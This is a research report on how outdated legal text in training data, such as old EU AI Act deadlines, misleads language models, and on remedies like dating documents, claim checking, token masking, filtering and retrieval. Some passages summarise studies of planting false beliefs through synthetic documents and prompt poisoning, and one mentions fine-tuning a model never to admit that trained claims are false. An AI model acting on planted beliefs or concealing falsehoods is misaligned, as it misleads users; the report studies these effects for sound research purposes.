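Models can also identify the more reliable source and still not rely on it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented subjects, including US government agencies, in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. When a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures, such as two budgets for the same agency, GPT-4o failed to give the reliable document's figure in 10% to 34% of cases, depending on the pair of sources. The reasoning model o4-mini failed in 1% to 7% of cases.

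The models did much worse when the only relevant document was unreliable and they should have declined to answer. OpenAI's o3 repeated the document's claim at least 99% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 37% to 71% of cases. These models are now old, but newer ones also have trouble with conflicting documents. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini web pages that disagreed on contentious questions. For about half the claims in its answers, some pages supported the claim and others contradicted it. Asking for a balanced answer barely changed this.

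A model's ratings may also repeat those of existing raters. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) measured how a model that processes both images and text rated the credibility of eight news brands. The model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, though with only eight brands the true figure could be much lower. They disagreed most about the Daily Mail, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as a questionable source and the model rated as mildly credible. Wikipedia's editors also restrict its use as a source. A developer who used the model's ratings would give the Daily Mail more weight than either group of human raters would, without new evidence about its accuracy.

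## Can errors be fixed with official texts, dates and claim checks?

Giving a whole website a single weight treats its current and outdated pages alike. Developers can instead add official texts to the training data, attach dates to documents, or check individual claims against the official record. The evidence is strongest for attaching dates, but most of that evidence comes from models that look up the law when they answer. No published experiment seems to have measured how using any of these remedies during pretraining changes what a model knows about current law.

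### Adding official texts

*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) contains about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources, with a focus on the United States. At roughly four characters per token, that is some 60 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the Common Crawl pool that Mohri and colleagues used. The collection includes statutes, regulations, court opinions, contracts and agency publications, as well as casebooks and legal analyses, which this report counts as commentary.

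Germany has newer collections. *Bundesrecht* (2026) contains 6,873 federal laws and regulations from the government's official website and stores each provision separately. *The German Commons* (2025) is a general collection of openly licensed German text, with 154 billion tokens, that includes decisions of the Federal Court of Justice.

The measured gains are small. Henderson and colleagues used their collection to train a version of BERT, an older type of model used mostly to classify text. It did about as well as smaller models trained on narrower legal material. A later survey, *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023), notes that their model did not beat a BERT model trained only on case law, probably because the collection was so varied. Since BERT doesn't write answers, these comparisons are weak evidence about whether a chatbot would give the right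 deadline.

Other filters may remove official texts from the training data. Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) warns that common toxicity filters could remove important parts of civil rights judgments, including *Brown v. Board of Education*, because judges quote offensive language. Developers would need to exempt official texts from these filters or add the texts back after filtering.

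### Why a statute may not answer a plain question

One test question in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) is whether a tenant in Germany can object to an eviction notice by email. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code required a written objection, which meant a signed letter. It now requires only "text form", and a reader has to turn to section 126b to learn that an email qualifies, so a model could memorise the current section 574b and still not know the answer.

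The AI Act's deadline for recruitment software is spread over even more text. The 2024 Act lists this software in Annex III and gives the old date in Article 113. The new date is in a separate regulation. Its full title, reproduced in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), names three regulations that it amends. A model has to combine the annex, the article and the amendment to work out that recruitment software must comply from 2 December 2027. Sometimes it also has to account for court rulings, as with Pennsylvania's postal ballots.

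Amendments are probably most common in the areas of law people ask about most. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) counted words such as "replaced" and "repealed" in 40 Greek laws. Laws on public administration, taxation and social security had the most of these words, usually in the opening articles, which tend to contain the main rules.

A consolidated text, which merges a law with its amendments, solves much of this problem. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023) describes a tool that turns each amending text into a small program and runs it on the law. The program must apply the changes exactly as written, without interpreting them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which language models produced an exact consolidated text for only 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.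 Current models may do better, but a curator who adds thousands of machine-made consolidations would add new mistakes in official-looking text.

Older versions of statutes are even harder to obtain. Prior and colleagues report that Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of past consolidated versions, so they relied on a privately run website.

Even a correct consolidated text is only one document among many memos. Developers could repeat it, but a model may then learn the wording better than how to apply it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents supporting a false claim and varied how much the documents differed from one another. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but a large difference on tasks where the model had to apply the claim without a reminder. If the same is true of accurate statements, a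 thousand copies of Article 113 would help less than a thousand different accurate documents about it, which someone would have to write and check.

Adding correct text late in training may also repair less than direct questions suggest. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals instead of the true ones and trained them further on the true ones. The models then favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in the card game described earlier, the program relying on their yes-or-no answers picked the right capital only 10.8% of the time, compared with 88.4% when it relied on models that had the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals. Accuracy in the game after correction was much higher, at 82.7%, when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would in ordinary pretraining.

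### Dates let two statements both be true

"High-risk obligations apply from 2 August 2026" was correct in March 2025, and "from 2 December 2027" is correct now. These statements conflict only if the model can't tell when each was correct. A developer can provide that information by putting a date before each document, much like the web-address labels described earlier. The model can then learn to associate the 2026 start date with earlier documents and the 2027 start date with later ones.

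In the earlier example of 100 documents about recruitment software, 60 give the old deadline and 40 give the current one. The table shows how a model that reproduces the proportions in its data would answer a question dated December 2026.

| Training documents | Probability of the current deadline |
|---|---|
| No dates | 40% |
| Dated, and all 60 outdated pages predate the amendment | 100% |
| Dated, but 20 of the 60 appeared after the amendment | 67% |

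Unlike source weighting, dating pages doesn't require judging which publisher is better. A law firm that was right in 2025 and is right again now, such as White & Case with *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, keeps full credit for both pages. But a date doesn't help with a page that was already out of date when it was published, and extraction often removes the date.

Researchers have tried several ways to build time into training. *TIME* (2026) describes a 2022 method that conditioned a model's output on timestamps. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes other methods, which trained separate models on separate periods or taught a model to guess when a document was written. *TiMoE* (2025) trains several expert models from scratch, each on text from one period, and merges their knowledge. Starting from scratch matters because a model already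 trained on later text may leak later facts into an earlier period.

Two families of small models now make cleaner experiments possible. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists 26 versions of ChronoGPT, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each has 1.55 billion parameters and training text that ends on the last day of its year. DatedGPT has 12 versions, covering 2013 to 2024. A researcher could ask every version the same question about a law and see how many years after an amendment the answer changes. If the change came long after the amendment, old commentary would be a likely reason. But these models wouldn't show whether date labels help, because each version's training text just ends at a different date.

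There is good evidence that models can store facts by date. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that certain attention heads, which move information between words, are mainly responsible for recalling facts tied to a particular year. Disabling these heads made the models worse at recalling such facts but left their other knowledge intact. The heads responded to both "In 2004" and "In the year…".

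Models also use dates in a prompt. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that a single outdated document in a prompt could overturn a correct answer in all four subject areas it tested. It then compared prompts with the same evidence, which was either still valid or outdated on the date in question. Copying only the model's internal representation of that date from one prompt to the other shifted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's preference between answers by 7.82 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 2,500. The shift in a Qwen model was 23.08 logits.

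### How much do dates help with law?

The best figures on legal questions come from Prior and colleagues, who tested models on 312 questions about German statutes. For 115 of them, the law had changed after the models' training ended. The others described events governed by an older version of the law. The researchers compared answers from memory, answers with web search, and answers from a system that read the date in the question and gave the model only the versions of provisions in force on that date.

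| Model | Version of the law needed | From memory | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Newer than its training | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than its training | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5–87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Older, one provision | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older, one provision | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8–81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older, one provision | 37.2% | 39.8% | 44.2–50.4% |

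The figures measure how often the legal conclusion was right. They overstate how well the models remembered the law, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a guess gets right half the time. For laws that had changed since training, none of the answers from memory had fully correct reasoning. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter on a subset of questions, so the date filter, and not only the statutes, improved accuracy.

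This is a test of looking things up, so pretraining with dates might achieve much less. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version of a law in force when the events happened usually governs, with exceptions, such as a new rule that fills a gap or better protects someone's rights. In one of the test's questions, a police officer orders a blood test for a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful then but became lawful on 24 August 2017, so a model that always gave the newest rule would get it wrong.

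A page's publication date is therefore a rough substitute for the period during which each provision applied, which is what a curator wants to know. Official texts can carry that period as a label, but most commentary can't because the writer didn't know when the rule would end. *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether models know when a version of a statute took effect and which version was in force on a given day. Medicine has a similar problem. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models' accuracy fell sharply when they were asked what an older guideline had recommended.

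Most people who ask about a deadline don't give a date. A chatbot can insert today's date into the prompt, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that the sense of the current year a model picks up from its pretraining text is hard to update later. A model might correctly repeat that it is December 2026 and still answer as if it were 2024.

Adding dates also doesn't fix errors about which country's rules apply. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a question about lead in factory workers' blood. Llama 3.1 70B answered with outdated American standards and missed an EU limit set in February 2024. If the worker was in France, newer text would fix only part of that answer, because the model also used the wrong country's standards. Developers who test date-labelled models also need current answer keys. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found outdated answers in existing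 benchmarks, so a model would lose points for answering those questions correctly.

### Checking each claim against the record

A claim checker would work in four steps. It would first extract claims from the text, each with a place, a duty, a group of systems and a date. The memo's sentence "High-risk obligations apply from 2 August 2026" should produce two claims, because it doesn't distinguish recruitment software from medical devices. The checker would then find the version of Article 113 in force on a chosen day, compare the dates, and delete, annotate or rewrite the passage.

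The date chosen for a claim check can change its result. The trade association Leaseurope published the new deadlines after the EU's legislators had adopted the amendment but before it appeared in the Official Journal. A checker run that week would have found only the old deadlines in the Journal and marked Leaseurope's article as wrong.

Checking a source against the law also takes more than matching dates. CMS's memo *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the same dates as the current law, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. But it describes them as the latest possible dates under a "final" scheme in which the duties would start earlier if technical standards were ready. The adopted regulation has fixed dates. A program that compared only the dates would miss this error, and a model can learn a false story from a passage whose figures are correct, as in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment.

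A checker can also make the opposite mistake and flag a harmless choice of words. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the right dates but writes that the "entry into force" of the high-risk rules has moved, when the usual EU term would be "application". A strict checker could discard a useful page over this.

What would it cost? Slocum and colleagues paid $16 to $80 to have small models write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or $0.0004 to $0.002 each. Suppose every step of the checker costs about as much, each page contains five checkable claims, and 5% of pages need rewriting. For one million pages about a law:

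| Step | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claims | 1 million | $400–2,000 |
| Compare each claim with the record | 5 million | $2,000–10,000 |
| Rewrite pages with an error | 50,000 | $20–100 |

The total, $2,420 to $12,100, is trivial for a large developer. At the same rate, checking the 3 billion pages that Common Crawl adds in a slow month would cost about $7 million to $36 million, so a developer would probably check only pages about law. These are prices for checking 500-token texts with small models from 2025. Longer pages and stronger checkers would cost more, and the estimate excludes the cost of building a dated official record, which may well be the largest expense.

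### How accurate are automated checkers?

Models grade answers well when they are given the correct one for comparison. Prior and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash grade legal answers against reference answers and asked a legal expert to grade 192 of them independently. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model and the expert agreed at 0.86 on whether the conclusion was right, but only 0.55 on whether the answer cited the right provisions. Grading was also less reliable for answers written without the filtered statutes, and those answers contained most of the mistakes.

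A curator's checker has to rely on a record that may have gaps, because it has no reference answer. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of such gaps using internet technical standards. For each of 48 cases in which one standard had replaced another, they gave four models an answer that cited the old standard. The models also saw both standards' titles, dates and summaries, and in some conditions a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed the old standards in those cases as still in force.

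| Model | Outdated citations caught without the record (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models had evidence that a newer standard existed, but they mostly followed the record. Changing the record's wording to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma again caught most of the replaced standards that the record had made it miss, but false alarms also returned. Without the record, the models had wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

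Those false alarms are the most relevant result for the AI Act, which the EU amended but did not replace. The 2024 regulation is still in force, and most of its articles still apply as published. A checker that labels the whole document either current or outdated would therefore be wrong about some of its provisions. It has to check each provision separately, and Shah and colleagues did not test partial amendments.

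For policy claims more broadly, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's test with fact-check summaries also suggests that the evidence a checker receives matters a great deal. None of these tests compared a checker's verdicts on web pages with a lawyer's.

False alarms would also do more harm in some pipelines than in others. Suppose 5% of a million pages are wrong and a checker catches 90% of the wrong ones. Suppose too that the rewriting model fixes every wrong page it receives but adds an error to every correct page it receives by changing a claim that was already right.

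| Correct pages flagged by mistake | Error share after deleting flagged pages | Error share after rewriting them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53% | 1.45% |
| 5% | 0.55% | 5.25% |

When a checker wrongly flags a correct page, deleting the page only loses good data, but rewriting it adds a new error. With 5% false alarms, rewriting leaves the data slightly worse than before. If the checker's record lacks an amendment, it would also make the same wrong change everywhere, producing the kind of coherent error that models learn most readily.

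### Deleting a passage instead of a page

Curators needn't drop a whole memo because of one date. During training, they can leave chosen tokens out of the loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens),

where mₜ is 0 for tokens in a false claim and 1 for all others. The model still reads the masked words as context but isn't trained to produce them. Alternatively, the curator can replace them with a marker so that the model never sees them.

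Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared token filtering with document filtering by trying to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving biology. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering harmed biology less. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

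This suits pages such as Mills's article, where a correct deadline sits next to an outdated one. But recognising an outdated date requires knowledge of the law, whereas a classifier can recognise medical words without any medical knowledge. The experiment shows that removing passages works once a curator has found them. However, a model that reads "High-risk obligations apply from" followed by a blank learns neither date and may guess.

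### Do models ignore text that is labelled false?

Annotation seems gentler, because the curator keeps the memo and puts a warning in front of it. Slocum and colleagues tried this by adding to every training document a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false.

The warnings weakened the models' belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims. When asked, the models easily identified the documents as untrustworthy, but they didn't use that ability in training. Making the warnings more conspicuous made no difference.

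An old deadline is a very plausible claim, so this is a serious argument against relying on labels such as "outdated". The loss formula suggests one reason, which is that training still rewards the model for predicting the false sentence after a warning. An instruction to pretend that the claims were true worked completely in training conversations but was less effective in ordinary documents, and web pages are ordinary documents.

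The experiment was a harder test than real curation would be, because every document about the claim supported it. A useful annotation would also include the correct fact, for example "The EU has since moved this date to 2 December 2027", and a curator could mask the old date as well. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

### What a rewriting model gets wrong

Correcting the sentence avoids the problem with labels. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study, models trained on corrected posts seldom repeated the arson story. The researchers also asked the models how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, and checked whether the answers fell above or below two thresholds. Answers were on the wrong side in 86 of 96 cases after training on the false posts, 68 after training on unrelated text, and 48 after training on the corrected posts. Rewriting the posts worked better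 on this measure than leaving them out, though no model ended up giving the true number, 24.

People wrote those corrections, but a model that rewrites at scale may reproduce what it learned in training instead. In *BLT* (2023), researchers pasted a slightly amended section of US law into a prompt and asked for its text. Claude 2.1 returned the unamended wording 17 times in 1,000. Claude 2.1 is now very old, but at the same rate, a job of 50,000 rewrites would restore the old law on 850 pages, and only checking would reveal the errors.

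Turning statutes into plain questions and answers is riskier. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 question-and-answer pairs for Prior and colleagues, and legal experts accepted 312. The rejection rate isn't an error rate, because some rejected pairs contained legal errors but others were just unsuitable for the test, such as those whose answer was the same under both versions of the law. Still, the model's work needed expert review even though it was given the correct statutes.

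### The three wrong sentences

The AI Act example has one outdated deadline, one proposal presented as law, and one voluntary scheme presented as a duty.

| Wrong sentence | Official texts | Dates | Claim check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026 | Only if the amended text outweighs the 2024 one | Yes, on pages older than the amendment | Yes, if the record includes the amendment |
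| The EU postponed the deadlines on 19 November 2025 | Partly | No | Yes, if the record shows each stage of the procedure |
| The AI Pact obliges providers to comply early | Partly | No | Yes, if the checker compares duties as well as dates |

Adding all of EUR-Lex could make the first error more common, because the 2024 Act contains the old deadline. For the second error, official texts include the Commission's proposal and the regulation that followed eight months later, but neither states that nothing changed on the day of the proposal. A model has to infer that from the two documents' dates. A careless checker might even approve the incorrect sentence after finding an official document about postponement with the same date.

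Dating the pages does not help correct the second and third sentences, which were already false when written. Checking the third also requires a source beyond the statute, because the description of the AI Pact as voluntary comes from the Commission's guide. A checker limited to regulations and judgments would find no entry for the Pact, and Shah and colleagues' results suggest that it might then let the sentence pass.

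## Is it better to remove misleading documents or to keep them?

A curator who finds a memo with an outdated deadline can delete it, correct it or leave it in the training data. In recent experiments, large models did better after training on unfiltered web text than on filtered text, but those results mostly concern junk, such as scrambled pages, which a large model can learn to keep apart from ordinary writing. The researchers who make the strongest case against filtering treat fluent false statements as an exception. For false legal memos, removal is the better default as long as documents with the right answer remain. Articles that mention the old claim to correct it are worth keeping.

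### Why removal can help

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 pages about recruitment software give the old deadline and 40 give the current one. If a model reproduces these proportions, deleting 10 outdated pages raises the probability of the current deadline from 40% to 44%, and deleting 50 raises it to 80%. The current deadline becomes the model's most probable answer only after the curator deletes more than 20 outdated pages.

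A filter that doesn't select for accuracy may not reduce the model's exposure to errors. In the earlier example of a million pages, such a filter kept 5,000 of the 50,000 wrong ones. If the developer then trains on the smaller dataset ten times to use the same amount of compute, the model encounters errors as often as it would in one pass over all the pages.

Limited memory is another reason to delete text. *Predictable Confabulations*, a 2026 paper on factual recall, cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that a model can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. Specifying one day in a ten-year span takes about 12 bits, so a model with 110 million parameters could store some 18 million dates if it learned nothing else. Once a model reaches its capacity, it memorizes less of each document as more are added, according to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). *Incompressible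 Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the result as a cut-off, where a model learns facts that appear often enough and misses rarer ones. Larger models have a lower cut-off, so they learn rarer facts.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that removing facts from training data can increase the number a model learns. Their method uses the training loss to limit how many facts the data contains and to even out how often each appears. With it, a model of 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia as it did with standard training, matching a model ten times larger trained on the full dataset.

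This supports deleting false memos less than it seems to. The method removes facts that take up space but can't be learned, whether or not they are true, which could include a county's early-voting hours. Evening out how often facts appear might weaken an error that was copied many times, but a large model has plenty of room for a few thousand wrong dates, and they do harm because they contradict the right ones.

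Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put a price on bad data with this formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the quality of the data, from just above 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Lower quality has the same effect as less data. If yes-or-no labels are flipped at random with probability η, D examples are in theory only as useful as D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. With 10% flipped, 100 examples are as useful as 64 clean ones, so a curator who could find and delete the ten mislabeled ones would do better with the remaining 90.

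The formula assumes random noise, which is also what the researchers added to their text. More data can average out random mistakes, but not an old date repeated in sixty memos, which is closer to Krestnikov's coherent errors.

The value of a filter also depends on how long training lasts. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied models that match images to captions, using a filter that kept the best-matched 10% of pairs. When training covered 128 million samples, filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million, unfiltered data did better, because training had by then repeated each filtered pair about 35 times. The researchers assume that a sample's usefulness halves after every τ repeats:

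usefulness after k repeats = initial usefulness × (1/2)^(k/τ)

A strict filter therefore suits a short training run better than a long one.

### Unfiltered text and large models

Mohri and colleagues tested the same idea on language models, asking how good a model each dataset could produce with unlimited computing power. They compared their 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five versions made using the filters described earlier. One version imitates the RefinedWeb dataset, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, also uses a quality classifier. For each dataset, they trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and looked for the lowest loss.

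Models trained on the unfiltered sample were the worst when compute was low and the best when it was high. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on the four most lightly filtered of the five filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on unfiltered text than on any filtered version after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner.

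One comparison looks unfair because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which the models trained on repeatedly. The researchers reran it with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text, and large enough models still did better with the full sample.

They also deliberately added junk, some of it random strings of letters and some of it extra web pages with the words in random order. The junk made small models worse, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages eventually improved the model, except when they outnumbered ordinary pages eight to one. Even in that case, the model was still improving when training stopped.

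Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together. A shuffled sentence about an amendment would be less useful, because it might contain both the old deadline and the new one without the word order that shows which replaced which.

For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten through a sample of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending these trends to all of Common Crawl, a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that today's largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, or 1/2,000 as many, and cite a forecast that runs will reach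 10²⁹ by 2030.

That is a long extrapolation, because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample they tested. One of their two methods assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which at 10³⁰ operations implies a model with around 17 trillion parameters. The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, so it doesn't show when unfiltered text would overtake a stricter filter. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to matter when compute is limited, and by their figures every developer's compute is limited today.

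### When bad text looks like good text

Random letters and scrambled pages are easy to recognise after a few words, so a large model can learn to predict them separately from other text. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple linear model. With enough capacity, it can fit several kinds of data without interference if their inputs don't overlap. Outdated memos fail that condition because they can match current ones word for word until the date.

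The researchers expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it trains on enough sentences like "The capital of France is Copenhagen", so their case against filtering depends on such text being rare. To check whether it is, they took questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords. They then used GPT-5 mini to classify whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer.

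| Subject | Average number of supporting documents | Average number of refuting documents |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. But the researchers call their study very brief, and they favoured subjects with rare keywords. None of the four subjects was law, although MMLU has several sections on it. Answers in the four subjects seldom change, whereas an amendment to a law can make thousands of accurate pages wrong on the same day. The crawl also ended more than three years before the change to the AI Act.

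Their appendix works out when a filter helps. If p is the share of relevant documents that are correct, and r is the share of wrong documents kept divided by the share of correct documents kept, then

share correct after filtering = p / [p + (1 − p) × r].

This is another form of the earlier formula for wrong and correct pages. It shows why the researchers' result for science and religion may not hold for a recently amended law.

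| Filter | If 95% of documents are correct | If 40% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps wrong documents half as often as correct ones (r = 0.5) | 97.4% | 57.1% |
| Ignores accuracy (r = 1) | 95% | 40% |
| Keeps wrong documents twice as often (r = 2) | 90.5% | 25% |

A good filter can change the model's most probable answer when most documents are out of date, but it adds little when nearly every document is right, and keeping everything is then reasonable. According to the appendix, a very strict filter may also remove almost every document relevant to a question, including the correct ones.

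The main measure in these experiments was also prediction loss rather than truth. A model lowers its loss by predicting the date that a page gives, whether that date is correct or outdated. Three benchmarks of school science and everyday reasoning showed roughly the same trends with more noise. The researchers acknowledge that models trained on the full pool may learn some inaccuracies.

### Must a model see a falsehood to reject it?

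Another argument for keeping bad text is that a model can't recognise or resist something it has never seen. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained billion-parameter models on a cleaned web dataset and added different amounts of 4chan text, keeping the amount of clean text the same. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic.

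| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity score, clean text only | Toxicity score, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts some of a model's internal activations away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. Without steering, the 4chan text made models more toxic, but it made the toxicity easier to remove. Weak steering worked better on the model trained with 4chan text than strong steering did on the model trained without it, and it harmed general language ability less. Once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data, adding more made steering less effective.

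The researchers think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. More examples help the model separate toxicity from them. A 2023 study that Li and colleagues cite also found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

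This probably doesn't extend to legal errors. Toxicity is a general trait that usually shows in the wording. The wording of "2 August 2026" or "2 December 2027" doesn't show whether the date is outdated, and a model can't learn to recognise outdated dates in general by seeing more of them. Filtering out toxic language also requires no knowledge of the law, unlike filtering out legal errors.

A model can, however, learn that a claim is wrong without training on the documents that make it. An article saying that the EU moved the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027 contains the old date, the new date and the relationship between them. A chatbot needs all three to respond correctly to someone who shows it an old memo. Rebutting false claims is therefore a good reason to keep corrections and histories, but not sixty memos that state the old date as current. In the bushfire study by Tian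 and Rizoiu, training on corrected posts led to fewer wrong conclusions than training on unrelated text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well improved models' behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of AI misbehaviour. The paper measured conduct rather than knowledge, but if facts work similarly, a curator might gain more by adding accurate explanations of an amendment than by deleting outdated documents.

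Deleting documents by keyword can also remove those that correct the error. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered out documents about hazardous biology. The stricter method used a list of blocked terms and removed 9.36% of documents in the final phase of pretraining. When a classifier also checked the flagged documents, the share fell to 4.96%, so the list had caught many that the classifier labeled harmless. A list containing "2 August 2026" would likewise catch articles explaining that the date had changed.

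Removing documents about a dangerous subject is meant to keep a model from learning it, but failing to learn a filing deadline is a poor result. If the only three pages about a county's rule are outdated, deleting them may lead the model to base its answer on other counties' rules. Whether that answer is more accurate than the old rule depends on how much the rule changed.

After pretraining, developers can also train a model to correct false statements in prompts. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), such statements reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 98.0% to 85.6%. Telling it to correct them raised accuracy to 88.2%, and fine-tuning it on examples that began with a correction raised it to 95.7%. But the model still needs to have learned the correct fact. If it learned an outdated deadline, it might wrongly "correct" a user who gave the current one.

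### What later training can repair

Developers who leave misleading documents in the pretraining data can't rely on further training to fix the errors if the new text doesn't mention them. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals for some countries, then continued training without any statements about those countries. The number of answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

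An error can also become harder to spot but remain harmful. As training on the false bushfire posts continued, answers giving the posts' figure of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong conclusions about whether the number exceeded a threshold rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The models had mostly stopped giving the exact figure but still gave one that was too high.

Some effects of pretraining are less persistent. Graf and colleagues found that after instruction training, about 40% of a planted preference remained in their smallest model and less than 15% remained in one with 709 million parameters.

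Direct correction works better, at least on direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models nearly always preferred the true capitals, but those that had originally learned false capitals in place of the true ones still failed the card game described earlier. In 696 of 825 games, a model favoured the true capital on all five direct tests, but its answers still led to a wrong card. The models rarely went back to the false capital, which won only 25 games. The result comes from three training runs of one model, and the damage was much smaller when the model had seen true statements alongside the false ones.

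Extra training has side effects too. Training Qwen3.5-9B on true statements about capitals lowered its MMLU score by about four points, nearly as much as training it on false ones did. A developer who taught a model each new amendment this way might make it worse at unrelated subjects.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) raises a more speculative concern. It found that fine-tuning a model on statements that contradict what it already believes can cause misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers didn't intend. In one experiment, the statements were false versions of 12 recent news events. A model can't distinguish a true update from a false claim if both contradict its earlier knowledge, so teaching it a new deadline might carry the same risk. But unlike legal updates, the training data in these experiments contained false claims, and one set also told the model never to admit that they were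 false.

The choice of correction data also matters. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning data checked against outside documents with data filtered by the model's own beliefs. The belief-filtered data contained fewer supported claims but produced more factual answers. Filtering by belief could be useful for facts that a model already partly knows, but it would be the wrong method for an amended law, because the model's beliefs about that law need to change.

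Researchers can sometimes reverse an error inside the model. Churina and colleagues found many of the changes caused by false training text in the model's later layers. They reversed up to 56.8% of these changes by patching, which means replacing some of the model's internal values. This helps show where the error lies, but a partial repair would still leave many wrong answers.

### What retrieval can repair

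Retrieval, in which a system gives the model documents to read as it answers, avoids many of these problems because it doesn't alter the model. In the German test described earlier, supplying the statutes in force more than doubled GPT-5.1's accuracy on recently changed laws, while ordinary web search helped far less. Retrieval can make up for much of what a model learned wrongly if the system finds the right version of the law. It can't help when a chatbot answers without searching, because the error is still in the model.

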